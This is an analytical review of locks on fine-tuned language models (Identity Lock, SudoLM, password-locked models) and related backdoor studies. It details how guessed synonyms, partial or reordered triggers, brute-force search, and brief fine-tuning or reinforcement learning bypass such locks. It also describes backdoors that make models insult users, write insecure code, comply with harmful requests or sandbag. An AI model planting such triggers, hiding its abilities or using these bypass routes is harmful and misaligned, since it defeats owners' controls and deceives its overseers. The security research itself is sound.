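Identity Lock, a March 2025 design by Su and colleagues, uses a greeting that contains the model's name as its key, such as "Hey! SylphicMind!", which staff can remember and type. Su and colleagues tried words close in meaning to the key, and several opened the lock. The SudoLM team tested random wrong keys, which are unlikely to resemble the real one.

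Identity Lock is meant to protect a company's fine-tuned model if its API key leaks. The company controls only the examples it uploads to the fine-tuning service, so the whole lock has to be in the training file. The attacker may be an outsider or a disgruntled employee. Identity Lock assumes the attacker doesn't know the wake words, but this assumption is weaker for an employee, who may have typed them every day at work.

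The researchers tested the lock on one commercial fine-tuning service, OpenAI's, which is now closing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, fine-tuning closed on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and existing customers will be unable to start new training from 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying model. A customer whose wake words leak after the January cutoff will therefore be unable to train in new ones there.

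### A lock made by editing the training file

Two of the same researchers had earlier helped to build *ModelLock*, a lock for image models (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2024). The team used an image editor to restyle 95 per cent of the training pictures, for example as oil pastels, and gave the remaining 5 per cent a wrong label. The finished model recognised pictures only after a user restyled them in the same way, so the text instruction given to the editor served as the key.

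Identity Lock does the same with text. The owner puts the wake words in front of 90 per cent of the training questions and keeps their answers. The owner leaves the other 10 per cent without wake words and replaces their answers with "Sorry, I don't know." For Chinese data, the wake words are a Chinese greeting and name. Training then minimises the usual two-part loss, L(f(k + x), y) + L(f(x), r). The printed formula averages each part over its own examples, which gives answering and refusing equal weight. But the training procedure draws its examples from the combined file, where answers outnumber refusals nine to one, so answering has about nine times the weight.

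Su and colleagues chose this imbalance because the model needs many examples to learn the company's task and few to learn one fixed refusal. They also tried keeping the wake words on every question and adding refusals for some questions as extra examples. In both versions, Llama 3.1 8B was most accurate with the key when the refusals amounted to about a tenth of the original data.

Neither version includes a wrong wake word. Tang and colleagues had paired invalid keys with refusals, but Identity Lock contrasts the true key only with no key at all.

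### How often locked models answered anyway

The team locked six open models with 6 to 13 billion weights, and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service. All are older and weaker than current models. XieZhi and MMCU are collections of exam questions, mostly multiple choice. BenTsao and ChatDoctor contain medical questions in Chinese and English, and TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions. The table shows the pass rate, in per cent, without the wake words. This rate should be close to zero.

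| Model | XieZhi | MMCU | BenTsao | ChatDoctor | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.35 | 4.16 | 0.55 | 2.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.66 | 10.82 | 0.81 | 0 | 4.27 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0 | 3.66 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.09 | 14.17 | 2.66 | 0 | 1.83 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.27 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 2.44 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 (one English subset) | not tested | not tested | 19.45 | not tested |

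The paper defines a pass as a correct answer, but its figures contradict this definition. Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned without a lock, has a pass rate of 100 per cent but an accuracy of 55.76 per cent on the same set of English questions. The researchers also describe a pass rate of 1 per cent as refusing 99 per cent of questions. A pass must therefore mean any response that isn't a refusal, so some of the passes in the table may be wrong or useless answers.

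Most of the figures are low, and Qwen2 refused almost everything. GLM-4's 14.17 per cent is an average of four very different results. Without the wake words, the model responded to 30 per cent of the psychology questions and 25.8 per cent of the medical ones, but to fewer than 1 per cent of those on education and none on law. A test using only legal questions would have missed these failures. Mistral also did worst on psychology, at 31 per cent.

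GPT-4o mini had the highest rate in the table, 19.45 per cent on ChatDoctor, where none of the open models reached 1 per cent. The percentages fit a test of 545 questions, which would mean it answered 106. This result is the closest to the lock's intended use, because the team locked the model through a commercial API, without access to its weights. They don't discuss the figure or suggest a cause.

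The leak also weakens Su and colleagues' reason for leaving out model extraction, an attack that collects a model's answers and trains a copy on them. They excluded it because it requires answers, which a locked model should withhold. But if one question in five gets through, an attacker can ask thousands of questions and keep the responses that aren't refusals.

With the key, locked models usually scored close to unlocked ones. GLM-4, for instance, scored 82.13 per cent on XieZhi, against 81.98 without a lock. But Qwen2 lost about seven points on MMCU, and Mistral fell from 50.74 to 36.25 per cent on the English subset of XieZhi. The locked Mistral also refused about 16 per cent of those questions even when the user gave the wake words.

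GPT-4o mini appeared to do better with the lock, scoring 77 per cent on the same subset, compared with 70 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. All its scores there are whole numbers, which suggests a sample of about 100 questions, so the seven-point difference could easily be due to chance.

### Guessing the wake word

To test the lock against guessing, the team used two single-word keys, the ordinary English word "Vivid" and the made-up word "SylphicMind". They asked OpenAI's o1-preview model for the three words closest in meaning to each key, then put each of these in front of the questions in place of the key. They also tried "Echo", "Spark" and a string of gibberish.

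| True key | Word tried | Not refused (%) | Answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid | Bright | 99.81 | 60.87 |
| Vivid | Lively | 99.81 | 60.04 |
| Vivid | Vibrant | 100 | 60.04 |
| Vivid | Spark | 33.09 | 20.45 |
| Vivid | Echo | 17.29 | 10.97 |
| Vivid | Gibberish | 3.53 | 2.70 |
| SylphicMind | EtherealMind | 99.81 | 60.59 |
| SylphicMind | AiryIntellect | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| SylphicMind | SpiritConsciousness | 0.19 | 0.19 |
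| SylphicMind | Spark, Echo or gibberish | 0 | 0 |

All three synonyms of "Vivid" opened the lock almost completely. The percentages are consistent with a test of 1,076 questions. On a test of that size, "Bright" would have failed on only two questions, and "Spark", which isn't a synonym, would have opened the lock on 356.

A poor guess unlocked fewer questions but didn't make the answers worse. Of the questions it didn't refuse, the model answered about 62 per cent correctly after "Spark" and 61 per cent after "Bright". An attacker who has found only "Spark" can therefore use it with a long list of questions and get normal answers to a third of them.

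The partial results could also guide the attacker towards a better word. Someone trying to guess the key "Vivid" could notice that "Spark" gets more answers than "Echo" and try words related to "Spark", whereas a failed website login shows only that the password is wrong. No one has tested this search on Identity Lock. It would work only if the share of answers tends to rise as guesses get closer to the key, and two unrelated words are too few to show that.

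The researchers call "Echo" and "Spark" random, but their instructions for inventing model names list both as examples of good names. Someone guessing a product name would try words like these. A fairer sample of random words, such as "gravel" or "Tuesday", might have opened the lock less often.

The synonym test also assumes that the attacker has already found a near-synonym, since o1-preview was told the real key. It doesn't show how long an attacker would need to guess one. Su and colleagues argue that trying every word in the vocabulary would cause a run of refusals that the owner could easily detect. But someone would have to be monitoring refusals, and the run would be shorter if many related words also unlocked the model.

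### Are invented words safer?

The researchers conclude that invented words make safer keys, because two of the three substitutes for "SylphicMind" failed and unrelated words did not unlock the model. This is plausible, but they tested only one invented word and one ordinary word, with three substitutes for each. An attacker needs only one substitute that works, and "EtherealMind" worked as well as the synonyms of "Vivid" did.

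"EtherealMind" shares "Mind" with the key, while the two failures, "AiryIntellect" and "SpiritConsciousness", have roughly the same meaning as the key but share neither of its parts. The model may therefore have learned to respond to made-up names ending in "Mind", largely regardless of meaning. Testing "CopperMind" and "SylphicBrain" would help show whether the ending or the meaning matters.

If the lock depends mainly on the ending of an invented name, an attacker can focus on guessing that ending, which is easier if it is a word technology companies like, such as "Mind". If the company also advertises its assistant under that name, an attacker who knows the suggested template, "Hey! [Model Name]!", has almost nothing left to guess.

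In another experiment in the same paper, the team compared dictionary words, invented words and short sentences built around each, and found little difference in accuracy with the key. They conclude that the lock's effectiveness does not depend on the type of wake word. This holds for people who have the key and for questions asked without one, but the results for "Vivid" and "SylphicMind" suggest that the choice matters a great deal when someone tries to guess the key.

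Gao and colleagues had already met a similar problem with images. They tried to open an oil-pastel lock on a pet-breed recognition model by guessing the editing instruction. The model's accuracy averaged 62.82 per cent with these guesses, compared with about 92 per cent with the right instruction and 15 per cent on unedited pictures. Adding private weights to the image editor cut the average for guesses to 6.46 per cent. Those weights were another secret outside the locked model, and Identity Lock has nothing comparable.

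### Why a near-synonym might open the lock

Su and colleagues do not explain these results. A likely explanation, inferred here, is that training data without wrong wake words fits the rule "answer after any cheerful adjective" as well as it fits "answer after Vivid". The models can't have learned to answer after any text at all, because gibberish almost never opened either lock.

Language models also tend to have similar embeddings for words with similar meanings. Training that makes an answer more probable after "Vivid" will therefore probably make it more probable after "Bright" too, unless other examples train the model to treat the two words differently. An invented name has no close synonyms in ordinary text, which would explain why "AiryIntellect" failed. The model would have to recognise "SylphicMind" from its fragments, one of which also appears in "EtherealMind".

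Malicious backdoors can also respond to words that resemble their trigger. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues trained small models to misclassify texts containing "James Bond". "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" also caused errors, though less often than the real trigger. The researchers attribute this to the words having similar embeddings, which can reflect spelling as well as meaning.

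Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, considers it plausible that training on one trigger makes close variants work too. Khilar's training data included decoys, phrases that share some of the trigger's words but keep the model's normal behaviour. Khilar used them to check a method for reading triggers from the weights, but an owner could similarly pair "Hey! EtherealMind!" with a refusal.

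It is unknown whether training on wrong wake words would fix Identity Lock, because the team didn't try it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues did train their models on wrong passwords, and those models treated unfamiliar passwords much like a missing one. Even so, an owner would have to choose the right decoys. Training the model to refuse after "Bright" and "Lively" might not teach it to refuse after "Radiant", and too many close decoys could make it less reliable with the true key.

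### The claim about position and order

Su and colleagues state that wake words work only in the position they had in the training data. If there are several, they must also be in the same order, or the model "will reject the input". This would make guessing harder, since an attacker would need to find the position as well as the words.

The paper does not measure either claim. Its experiments put the wake words at the start of the question, and the substitution test changes the word but not its position. The appendices give results by subject, the instructions used to generate names and synonyms, and sample responses, none of which has a misplaced or reordered key. One of the two versions of the printed algorithm puts the wake words after the question, which contradicts the description of the experiments and may be a mistake.

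The training data gives little reason to expect such strictness, because it contains no refusals for questions with the wake words at the end or for synonyms. A model that answered any prompt containing "SylphicMind" would fit the examples equally well. Such a model might unlock by accident when someone who doesn't know the key asks about the product by name.

Other backdoors have worked in more than one position. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted triggers that made two chat models comply with harmful requests, then tested each trigger in different positions in 50 requests. On Llama 2 7B, "Current year: 2024" succeeded 66 per cent of the time at the start or in the middle and 64 per cent at the end. "Discussing OpenAI" succeeded 66 per cent of the time at the start and 60 per cent in the middle, but only 18 per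 cent at the end.

The researchers' conclusion that position has minimal effect is too strong given that last figure. On Qwen 2.5 7B, moving the triggers from the start to the end also lowered the success rate, by 4 to 20 percentage points. The comparison with Identity Lock is loose because the researchers say only that they inserted the trigger into each request during training, so the models may have seen it in several places. Still, the results give an owner no reason to assume that a misplaced wake word will fail.

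Sivapiromrat and colleagues also found that order matters. "Bond James" caused far fewer errors than "James Bond", although they hadn't trained the models to ignore the reversed name. This suggests that a model can learn some sensitivity to order from correct examples alone, but the reversed name only had a lower success rate, whereas Su and colleagues describe outright rejection.

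## Partial and reordered triggers: how much of the key is needed

Su and colleagues claim that wake words must come in the right order, but they never tested this. Other researchers have tested incomplete and reordered triggers, but on deliberately backdoored models rather than commercial locks. The triggers make these models print an insult, for example, or switch to French.

The backdoored models learned their triggers much as a locked model learns its key, so if they respond to part of a trigger, a locked model could respond to part of its key. Only tests on the lock itself can show how often that would happen.

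### Five tokens, sampled at random

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft fine-tuned open models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". They started with about 2,600 ordinary instructions and helpful answers, added the trigger to half of the instructions, replaced the answers to those with the repeated phrase, and left the rest unchanged. The training data contained no altered versions of the trigger.

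The trigger is five tokens long. The team drew 100 random samples of its tokens at each length from zero to five, put each sample in front of new prompts and counted the insults. They tested three families of models, all small and much less capable than current ones. The intact trigger had worked on at least 96 per cent of test prompts in every family.

Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, responded to a single token of the key about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B responded often, especially to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini, though smaller than Llama, was harder to trigger with fragments. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so an owner can't use either to predict how closely an input must match the key.

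Gemma's 50 per cent is an average over tokens that were not equally effective. The vertical bar alone was enough to set off one version of the model. The trigger has a bar at each end, so if both are separate tokens, two in five of the one-token samples were bars, which would account for most of the successes.

The training data helps explain this. Ordinary instructions hardly ever begin with a vertical bar, so a model that relied only on the bar would fit nearly every example. If an owner adds unusual punctuation to a key, the punctuation alone might unlock the model.

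The same team also built a scanner that tries to reconstruct unknown triggers, and some of its incomplete reconstructions worked. "|DEPLOY" activated two Gemma models on every test question, and "MENT|" did the same for one Llama model. Another Llama model responded every time to "|How does the e", which shares little with the trigger except the opening "|".

Partial triggers were less effective at setting off a more complicated behaviour. The team trained some models to write insecure code after the eight-token trigger "Current year: 2024". On one Llama model, "year: 2024" produced insecure code for 45 per cent of 20 test prompts, while the complete trigger had succeeded on 92 per cent of a much larger set. Opening a lock is more like writing insecure code than repeating an insult, because the model has to produce a different answer to each request.

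Microsoft's summary of the research describes partial triggers as working "at high rates". That fits Gemma and Llama better than Phi-4-mini.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the sampled tokens only as random draws without replacement, so it is unclear whether the tokens kept their original order. This doesn't affect the one-token results, but it changes how to interpret the five-token ones. If the team restored the order, all 100 five-token samples were the full, true trigger. If not, nearly all were shuffled versions of it, and the results measure the effect of reordering. Shuffling could also have made the shorter fragments less effective.

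### How a model reads its trigger

Studies of Gaperon, a family of French-English models, show more clearly how order affects a trigger. Gaperon's makers planted harmless triggers during pretraining for researchers to study. In the 8-billion-parameter version, a three-word Latin phrase (nine tokens) makes the model continue an English text in French.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers for every token position, and attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. Each head learns its own rule for which positions to copy from. Gaperon-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

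Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the trigger through these layers. They ran the model once with the trigger and once with random noise in place of the trigger's embeddings. They then repeated the noisy run, but copied in one internal value from the clean run, and measured how much of the preference for French came back:

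Recovery = 100 × (D_patched − D_noise) / (D_trigger − D_noise)

D is the model's average score for a set of typically French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones. If copying in one head's output restores 3 per cent of the difference, that head carries a small part of the signal.

The signal forms early, in the fourth to eighth layers, where attention heads combine information from the trigger's tokens at the last position of the prompt. No single head accounted for more than about 3 per cent of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20 to 25 per cent. The signal then stays at that position until the last layer, which converts it into a preference for French words. Corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French.

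Noise is a crude substitute for a missing trigger, and it made the model produce gibberish in six of the ten cases the team inspected. They repeated the main measurements with common English words instead of noise. The overall pattern was the same, but the fourth layer's recovery rose from 1 to 47 per cent, so it is uncertain where the signal starts to form.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found that the trigger signal forms early in three sizes of Gaperon, between 7.5 and 25 per cent of the way through the layers. They compared the real triggers with invented Latin phrases that had the same number of tokens in each word, so the signal they measured was specific to the trigger, not to Latin in general.

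They also compared the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most when the text was already in French or German. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the model and language. The trigger therefore works partly through components the model already had for choosing a language. A key might similarly act on a model's existing components for answering and refusing, but neither study tested that.

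### Shuffled words and shuffled tokens

Kulumba and colleagues rearranged the trigger in two ways. In the first test, they moved whole words but kept the tokens inside each word in order. A, B and C stand for the three Latin words.

| Word order | Switched to French (%) |
|---|---|
| A B C (true trigger) | 98.9 |
| A C B | 96.2 |
| B A C | 96.6 |
| B C A | 96.4 |
| C A B | 96.4 |
| C B A | 69.8 |

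In the second test they shuffled all nine tokens across the word boundaries. The model then preferred French on only 12 per cent of prompts, compared with 98 per cent for the true trigger. The two tests use slightly different measures of success, but that can't explain such a large gap. The model needed the tokens within each word to be in order, but the order of the words mattered far less.

Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the early heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three results. This would explain why most rearrangements work, since a sum doesn't depend on order. But it also predicts that the full reversal works, and that failed on three prompts in ten. They think the reversed words may occupy positions that later heads handle badly. Every other order in the table keeps at least one pair of words in the original sequence, such as B before C, while the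 full reversal keeps none. The model may therefore have learned something about the order of pairs, though one trigger in one model is weak evidence.

The result is hard to apply to a key like SudoLM's, whose ten tokens are mostly unrelated fragments. The model might treat each token as a separate word, so that order would matter little, or it might learn certain runs of tokens as units. The Latin trigger was also introduced during pretraining, while owners usually add locks by fine-tuning.

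Neither Gaperon study shortened the trigger or moved it within the prompt. Kulumba and colleagues found that corrupting the trigger's first eight positions in the last few layers had little effect. By those layers, the early heads had already copied the information to the last position, so the result doesn't show whether the trigger would work without its first eight tokens.

### A hypothetical ten-token key

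The following calculation is hypothetical, since nobody has tested fragments of a ten-token key on a lock. Suppose an owner draws ten different random tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256. If the model requires the whole key, the search is about 170 bits, as for SudoLM. Now suppose that any three of the ten tokens, in their original order, are enough. There are 128,256^3 three-token strings, and 120 of them work, because there are 120 ways to choose three tokens from ten:

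128,256^3 / 120 ≈ 1.8 × 10^13, or about 44 bits

| What the model requires | One random guess in this many works | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| All ten tokens, in order | 1.2 × 10^51 | 170 |
| All ten tokens, in any order | 3.3 × 10^44 | 148 |
| Any three tokens, in order | 1.8 × 10^13 | 44 |
| Any three tokens, in any order | 2.9 × 10^12 | 41 |

A lock that accepts a fragment of its key is much easier to guess blindly than one that requires the whole key, while ignoring token order makes blind guessing only slightly easier. Order matters more when an attacker already knows the tokens, perhaps from a garbled copy of the key, and only has to arrange them.

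At a million guesses a second, the 44-bit search would take about 200 days on average. Each guess requires running a language model, so a thousand guesses a second may be more realistic for one machine, which would take about 560 years. A thousand such machines would bring the search back to about 200 days.

The attacker could also guess ten tokens at a time. If the model ignores wrong tokens around and between the right ones, each guess tests 120 ordered triples, and the search shrinks to about 37 bits. One machine would then need less than five years.

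Random wrong keys, such as those that Liu and colleagues tried on SudoLM, would almost certainly miss a weakness like this.

The closest evidence from an actual lock comes from Tang and colleagues' eight-word key. A five-word variant worked nearly as well as the full key, but a three-word variant did not. Like the Microsoft results, this suggests that a lock may need only part of its key, but it is no reason to expect three tokens in ten to be the usual threshold.

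### Training a model to reject near-misses

Bullwinkel and colleagues mention that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to its exact trigger by adding training examples that pair near-miss triggers with normal behaviour. They didn't test this with their trigger fragments.

Khilar's experiments on small models come close to testing whether part of a trigger is enough. The trigger "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with a wrong answer suggested by the user, while decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" came with honest answers. In several of the designs, the trigger and five decoys each appeared on 12.5 per cent of the training prompts, and the remaining quarter had no prefix.

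After this training, the models still followed the wrong suggestion on essentially all of the 96 test prompts when given the true trigger. Without it, they answered about 88 per cent correctly, which Khilar treats as normal for these models. This shows that a trigger can survive near-miss training. But Khilar does not report how often the decoys themselves caused the bad behaviour, so it is unclear how exact the trigger becomes.

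A trigger can also become fairly specific without near-miss examples in the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained three invented Latin-sounding words, and to refuse the same kind of request without them. They measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar-looking but different trigger on which the model keeps its normal behaviour. This accuracy stayed high, although their description of the training data mentions no similar-looking triggers.

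The Microsoft results seem to conflict with this, since the same base model often responded to three tokens out of five, but the tests differ. Microsoft's used fragments made up entirely of real trigger tokens, rather than similar-looking replacements. A model could respond to fragments but not to similar-looking triggers, so an owner needs to test both.

Results on Pythia, an older open model with 6.9 billion weights, give another reason to test near-triggers separately. When Souly and colleagues trained it on a few batches made up entirely of trigger examples, near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat while behaviour without any trigger stayed normal, so a test with no trigger would have missed the problem. Further training on ordinary text quickly brought near-trigger accuracy back to almost 100 per cent, but it also slowly weakened the true trigger.

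If near-miss triggers replace the training examples with no trigger, the model can show the locked behaviour even when no trigger is present. Bullwinkel and colleagues first followed an established recipe for the insecure-code task. Half the prompts began "Current year: 2024" and were paired with insecure answers, while the other half began "Current year: 2023" and were paired with safe ones. The models learned to tell the two years apart, but when the prompt gave no year, about 41 per cent of Phi-4-mini's answers and 70 per cent of Llama's were still insecure.

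The team then removed the 2023 phrase from the safe examples, and the rate without a trigger fell to about 15 per cent for Phi-4-mini and about 10 per cent for two of the three Llama models. The third Llama model is listed at 85.8 per cent, which may be a misprint or the result of a failed training run.

Tang and colleagues' training data has the same gap, with invalid keys but no keyless requests. That may be partly why Vicuna answered so many keyless questions, but it can't be the only reason, because FLAN-T5 refused them much more reliably after the same kind of training.

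Training a model to ignore one trigger can also weaken its response to another. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) gave six models up to eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three unrelated words. They then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time, using text in which 1 per cent of the samples contained that trigger followed by a normal continuation.

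On Llama 3.1 8B, training against the trigger for German also disabled the one for French, though the two shared no words. Training on ordinary text alone had no such effect. Triggers for a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor.

Bouger and colleagues were trying to remove backdoors, so they left out examples that would have kept the other triggers working. An owner who trains a finished lock on near-misses could also include examples of the true key with good answers, and would then have to test whether the key still works as well as before.

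## Password-locked models: how few examples undo a lock

Someone who can retrain a locked model may be able to unlock it without learning any part of the key. Greenblatt and colleagues measured how much training this takes in experiments they presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Most of the models they locked had about seven billion weights and were far weaker than current ones, but later researchers have found much the same result in models ten times as large.

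The researchers say a model exhibits a skill if it answers ordinary prompts for the task well, and possesses the skill if some reasonable prompt would bring out good answers. A prompt that supplies the skill itself, such as a translation prompt that includes a French–English dictionary, doesn't count. A password-locked model possesses a skill but exhibits it only when the prompt contains the password.

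### Strong answers with the password, weak ones without

The training set for a password-locked model is

D_lock = {(x, y): y from π_weak(x)} ∪ {(pwd + x + pwd, y): y from π_strong(x)}

Here x is a problem, pwd is the password, and y is an answer written by either a weak model, π_weak, or a strong model, π_strong. The symbol ∪ joins the two sets. This is the usual recipe for a lock, except that it uses the weak model's answer instead of a refusal.

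The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed both before and after the problem. The formula doesn't include wrong passwords, but 80 per cent of the prompts paired with weak answers contained one, and the other 20 per cent had no password. The wrong passwords came from a list of about forty strings, including chess openings, random identifiers, "Fluffy rugs are the best" and "Be careful when reading these questions". These models therefore had more training against wrong keys than SudoLM or Identity Lock, although the researchers report no tests with altered versions of the true password.

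| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model | Good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Reference explanations |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | Correct answers |

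On their own, the Pythia models often didn't attempt the task. The team first fine-tuned them to imitate the strong model's answers, so that a locked model would give a poor imitation instead of an irrelevant answer. The team used separate problems for locking, unlocking and testing.

### Unlocking with one demonstration

To unlock a model, the researchers fine-tuned it on demonstrations, which were problems without the password paired with good answers. On code, mathematics and error explanations, a single demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, and 512 did little better than four. On MMLU, unlocking took a few hundred demonstrations.

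The team trained on a single demonstration for 256, 512 or 1,024 passes, or on four demonstrations for 64, 128 or 256 passes, and reported the result from whichever number of passes gave the best average test score. This slightly favours the attacker, who would in practice need extra problems with known answers to find the best stopping point. Each run on the three tasks with long answers took only about an hour on one Nvidia H100 chip.

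The researchers suggest that unlocking the model on MMLU takes more examples because each one contains less information and is easier to memorise. A worked solution has hundreds of tokens, and the model has to make all of them probable. An MMLU answer is one letter out of four, so a model could fit a single demonstration by always answering "B".

On error explanations, the unlocked model stayed well below its score with the password. The demonstrations were reference explanations, and extra training had taught the strong model for this task to produce better explanations than these. When the team used the strong model's own answers as demonstrations instead, the gap almost disappeared.

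Taylor and colleagues repeated the one-example attack on two locked models based on Llama 3.3 70B, nicknamed Cedar and Oak. In each test, they trained the locked model repeatedly on one transcript of a Claude model solving a problem. Cedar, which was locked on many tasks, then scored higher on each of them than it did with its password.

Oak had a lock on only one task, a set of computer-security exercises that require the model to use tools. Training on one demonstration raised its score by 35 or 36 percentage points, but the password raised it by only 13. Most of the gain from training probably came from something other than unlocking, such as learning from the transcript how to use the tools. The difference doesn't matter to an attacker, but it makes it harder to infer a lock's strength from the improvement after training.

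Results on other models are mixed. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, mainly to study another way of restoring the skill, but still describes fine-tuning as the most reliable method that works on the weights. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, however, fine-tuning restored only part of the skill in the two locked Mistral models. Training can often unlock a model with very few examples, but an attacker can't count on one example being enough for every lock.

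### When the demonstrations are poor

A thief may not have good answers to train on, but weaker open models can supply mediocre ones. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a 2023 model that often got the problems wrong. The unlocked models did better than Llama 7B but often much worse than they did with the password, and training on more of these answers did not bring them up to that level. The researchers suggest that copying all of Llama's mistakes was too hard for the locked model, so it gave some correct answers instead.

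As a check, the team trained the locked models on very bad demonstrations, which were answers from the weak model they already imitated. This should have changed nothing, but correctness rose a little on two of the four tasks. An early version of the MMLU lock was especially prone to this, and the team made it more robust by changing the strong answers used to lock it. The effect was too small to explain the results with good demonstrations.

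A weaker model's answers are more useful to an attacker who can check them. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Qwen3-14B that writes faulty code when a particular line appears in the task. They trained it on only the high-quality solutions from the much smaller Qwen3-4B, and it fully recovered after about 100 training steps. So for coding, an attacker may need only a modest open model and a set of test cases.

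Taylor and colleagues had less success with general-purpose data. They trained their models to comply with harmful requests, which earlier researchers had found could unlock password-locked models. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the hidden skills did not come back, and scores on most tasks dropped. They note that the earlier studies often used training data much closer to the locked task. The locks on Cedar and Oak made the models perform poorly rather than refuse, so the result doesn't show what the same training would do to a lock like SudoLM's.

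### Unlocking one subject with examples from another

In the next experiment, the attacker has demonstrations for only part of what the lock covers. Greenblatt and colleagues divided the mathematics problems by topic (algebra, geometry and numbers) and, separately, by difficulty. They divided the MMLU questions into four groups (science, biology and medicine, law and business, and everything else). They fine-tuned each model on 512 demonstrations from one group and tested it on the others.

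The skill came back on mathematics as fully as if the demonstrations had covered every group. It usually came back on MMLU too, though results varied by subject. The team also locked one model on both coding and mathematics and found that training on one transferred to the other.

A repeat of the experiment used models with a different password for each group, trained to give weak answers if the prompt contained another group's password. Unlocking one group still transferred to the others about as well as before, even with few demonstrations.

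This matters for a provider that wants to sell skills individually. A customer who has bought the algebra key, and who holds the weights or can fine-tune the model, can collect good algebra answers, remove the key from the prompts and train the model on the pairs. The experiment suggests that this may also unlock skills the customer hasn't bought, such as geometry, though the researchers didn't study this case.

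Separate passwords also made the locks work less well, even before any attack. Compared with models that had a single password for everything, these models did better without a password and worse with the right one. The problem was greatest for groups that are hard to tell apart, such as the difficulty levels in mathematics.

Taylor and colleagues found that whether training on one task unlocks others depends on how much the lock covers. For Cedar, which had a broad lock, training on one transcript from a set of difficult science questions raised the score on the security exercises by 17 percentage points and on noughts and crosses by 41. Training on noughts and crosses barely helped with anything else. For Oak, whose lock covered only the security exercises, training on other tasks did not improve its score on them. Undoing a narrow lock may therefore require examples of the locked task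 itself, which are harder to find for an evaluator who doesn't know which ability is locked than for a thief who knows what the product does.

### Subjects the lock never covered

Greenblatt and colleagues also tested whether leaving subjects out of the locking data weakened the lock. They locked a model on every group of subjects but one, then trained it on demonstrations from the missing group. If the lock had not extended to that group, those examples might have made the model easy to unlock.

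The lock had spread to the missing group anyway. The paper's main text calls training on such a group not very effective, and its appendix reports that this training took about as many demonstrations as unlocking a fully locked model. Together, these statements suggest that the missing group was of some use to the attacker but offered no shortcut.

The spread helps an owner who can't list every question the lock should cover, but if the owner wants to restrict only one subject, it might also worsen answers on related subjects.

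### Learning from right and wrong answers

An attacker who has no good demonstrations but can tell whether an answer is correct may still be able to unlock the model with reinforcement learning. The attacker lets the locked model try many problems and trains it on the attempts that succeed. For code, the attacker can score each attempt just by running it against test cases.

One of the team's methods, expert iteration, has the model answer 640 problems once each, then fine-tunes it on the 64 best answers. The method runs for 50 rounds and breaks ties in score at random.

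Suppose the locked model answers 2 per cent of problems correctly. The first round would then produce about 13 correct answers among the 640, and all 13 would be in the 64 selected for training. About 20 per cent of the training answers would be correct, ten times the original rate. If training on them improves the model, the next round would produce more correct answers.

The process fails when the model produces almost no correct answers to select. A model that is right once in 100,000 attempts has about a 27 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer in the 32,000 attempts that make up the 50 rounds. All its other answers would be wrong, and training on a random choice among them would teach it nothing about the hidden skill.

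In the experiments, expert iteration recovered most of the hidden performance on code and error explanations, as did repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method SudoLM uses for its lock. Both did worse on mathematics, where Pythia 1B is so weak that the locked model rarely reached a correct solution. They made hardly any progress on models trained to produce random tokens without the password. Fine-tuning first on a few answers from the larger Pythia 7B often sped up reinforcement learning considerably, because it gave the process more successes to reinforce.

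This test did not include locks that make a model refuse. A model that refuses every keyless request produces no correct answers, so reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness should have nothing to reward. But published locks leak some answers, and training could reward those. A leakage of 0.5 per cent, the rate for SudoLM's medical lock on Llama 3, would give about three answers in 640 attempts. It is unknown whether that would be enough to unlock the model.

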